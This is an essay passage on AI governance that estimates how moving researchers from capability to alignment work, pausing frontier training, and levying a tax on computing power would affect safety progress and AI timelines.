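Suppose such a company moves 200 capability researchers to alignment for three months. That provides 50 person-years of work even if no rival joins in. If its rivals also pause for those three months, the field's 400 existing alignment researchers gain another 100 person-years. The 50 person-years overstates the benefit because people new to alignment would spend much of the time learning, so in a short pause they should probably start with testing and security work. The company would also lose part of its lead, which is why the promise to resume matters.

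Irving also disputes the idea that companies will more readily promise to pause on the condition that others pause too. To keep such a promise, a company has to judge from ambiguous evidence what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, and he thinks companies seldom act on evidence like that. A company that stops for a limited time without that condition can watch what happens.

Whether moving staff to safety work also slows capability research depends largely on which staff move. In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Better security makes it harder for rivals to steal a model, but reliability and privacy mostly benefit customers. Product engineers don't usually train frontier models, so the main effect of losing them was probably that customers got features later. The move was therefore more of an investment in safety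 than a slowdown. The company came closer to doing both in November, when it announced a delay to a training run and a further move of staff to safety and security.

Moving researchers from capability work to safety speeds up safety research much more than it slows AI, because the capability field is so much larger. If progress in a field grows with the square root of its number of researchers, moving 1 per cent of 100,000 capability researchers to an alignment field of 400 would make alignment progress 87 per cent faster, provided the newcomers were as good as the people already there. Capability research would slow by only about half a per cent, which would add nine days to a five-year timeline.

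A levy on computing power, such as the chip tax Jones asked about, would both slow capability research and fund safety research. In *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, Shapira explains that Casper favours taxing frontier companies to keep them in check but would not want the money to go to alignment.

Suppose companies spend $200 billion a year on computing power for capability research, and a levy doesn't change that total. A levy of 1 per cent would raise about $2 billion a year, several times what the safety field probably gets from donors. If the pace of research depends on the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, the levy would again delay AI by about nine days over five years.

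A 50 per cent levy would seriously slow progress. Companies could afford a third less computing power, so five years of progress would take just over six. But the levy would raise about $67 billion a year, far more than the safety field could spend well. A government that wanted both the delay and the safety funding would have to base the rate on the delay and spend most of the revenue on something else. It would also need other countries to adopt a similar levy, or companies would move their training abroad.

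Funding safety research this way could give researchers a financial stake in the activity they are supposed to make safer. If the levy were their main income, a pause in frontier training would cut their budget just when the extra time had made their work more valuable. A government could avoid this by putting the revenue into a fund and spending it over many years, so that research continued at the same rate during a pause.
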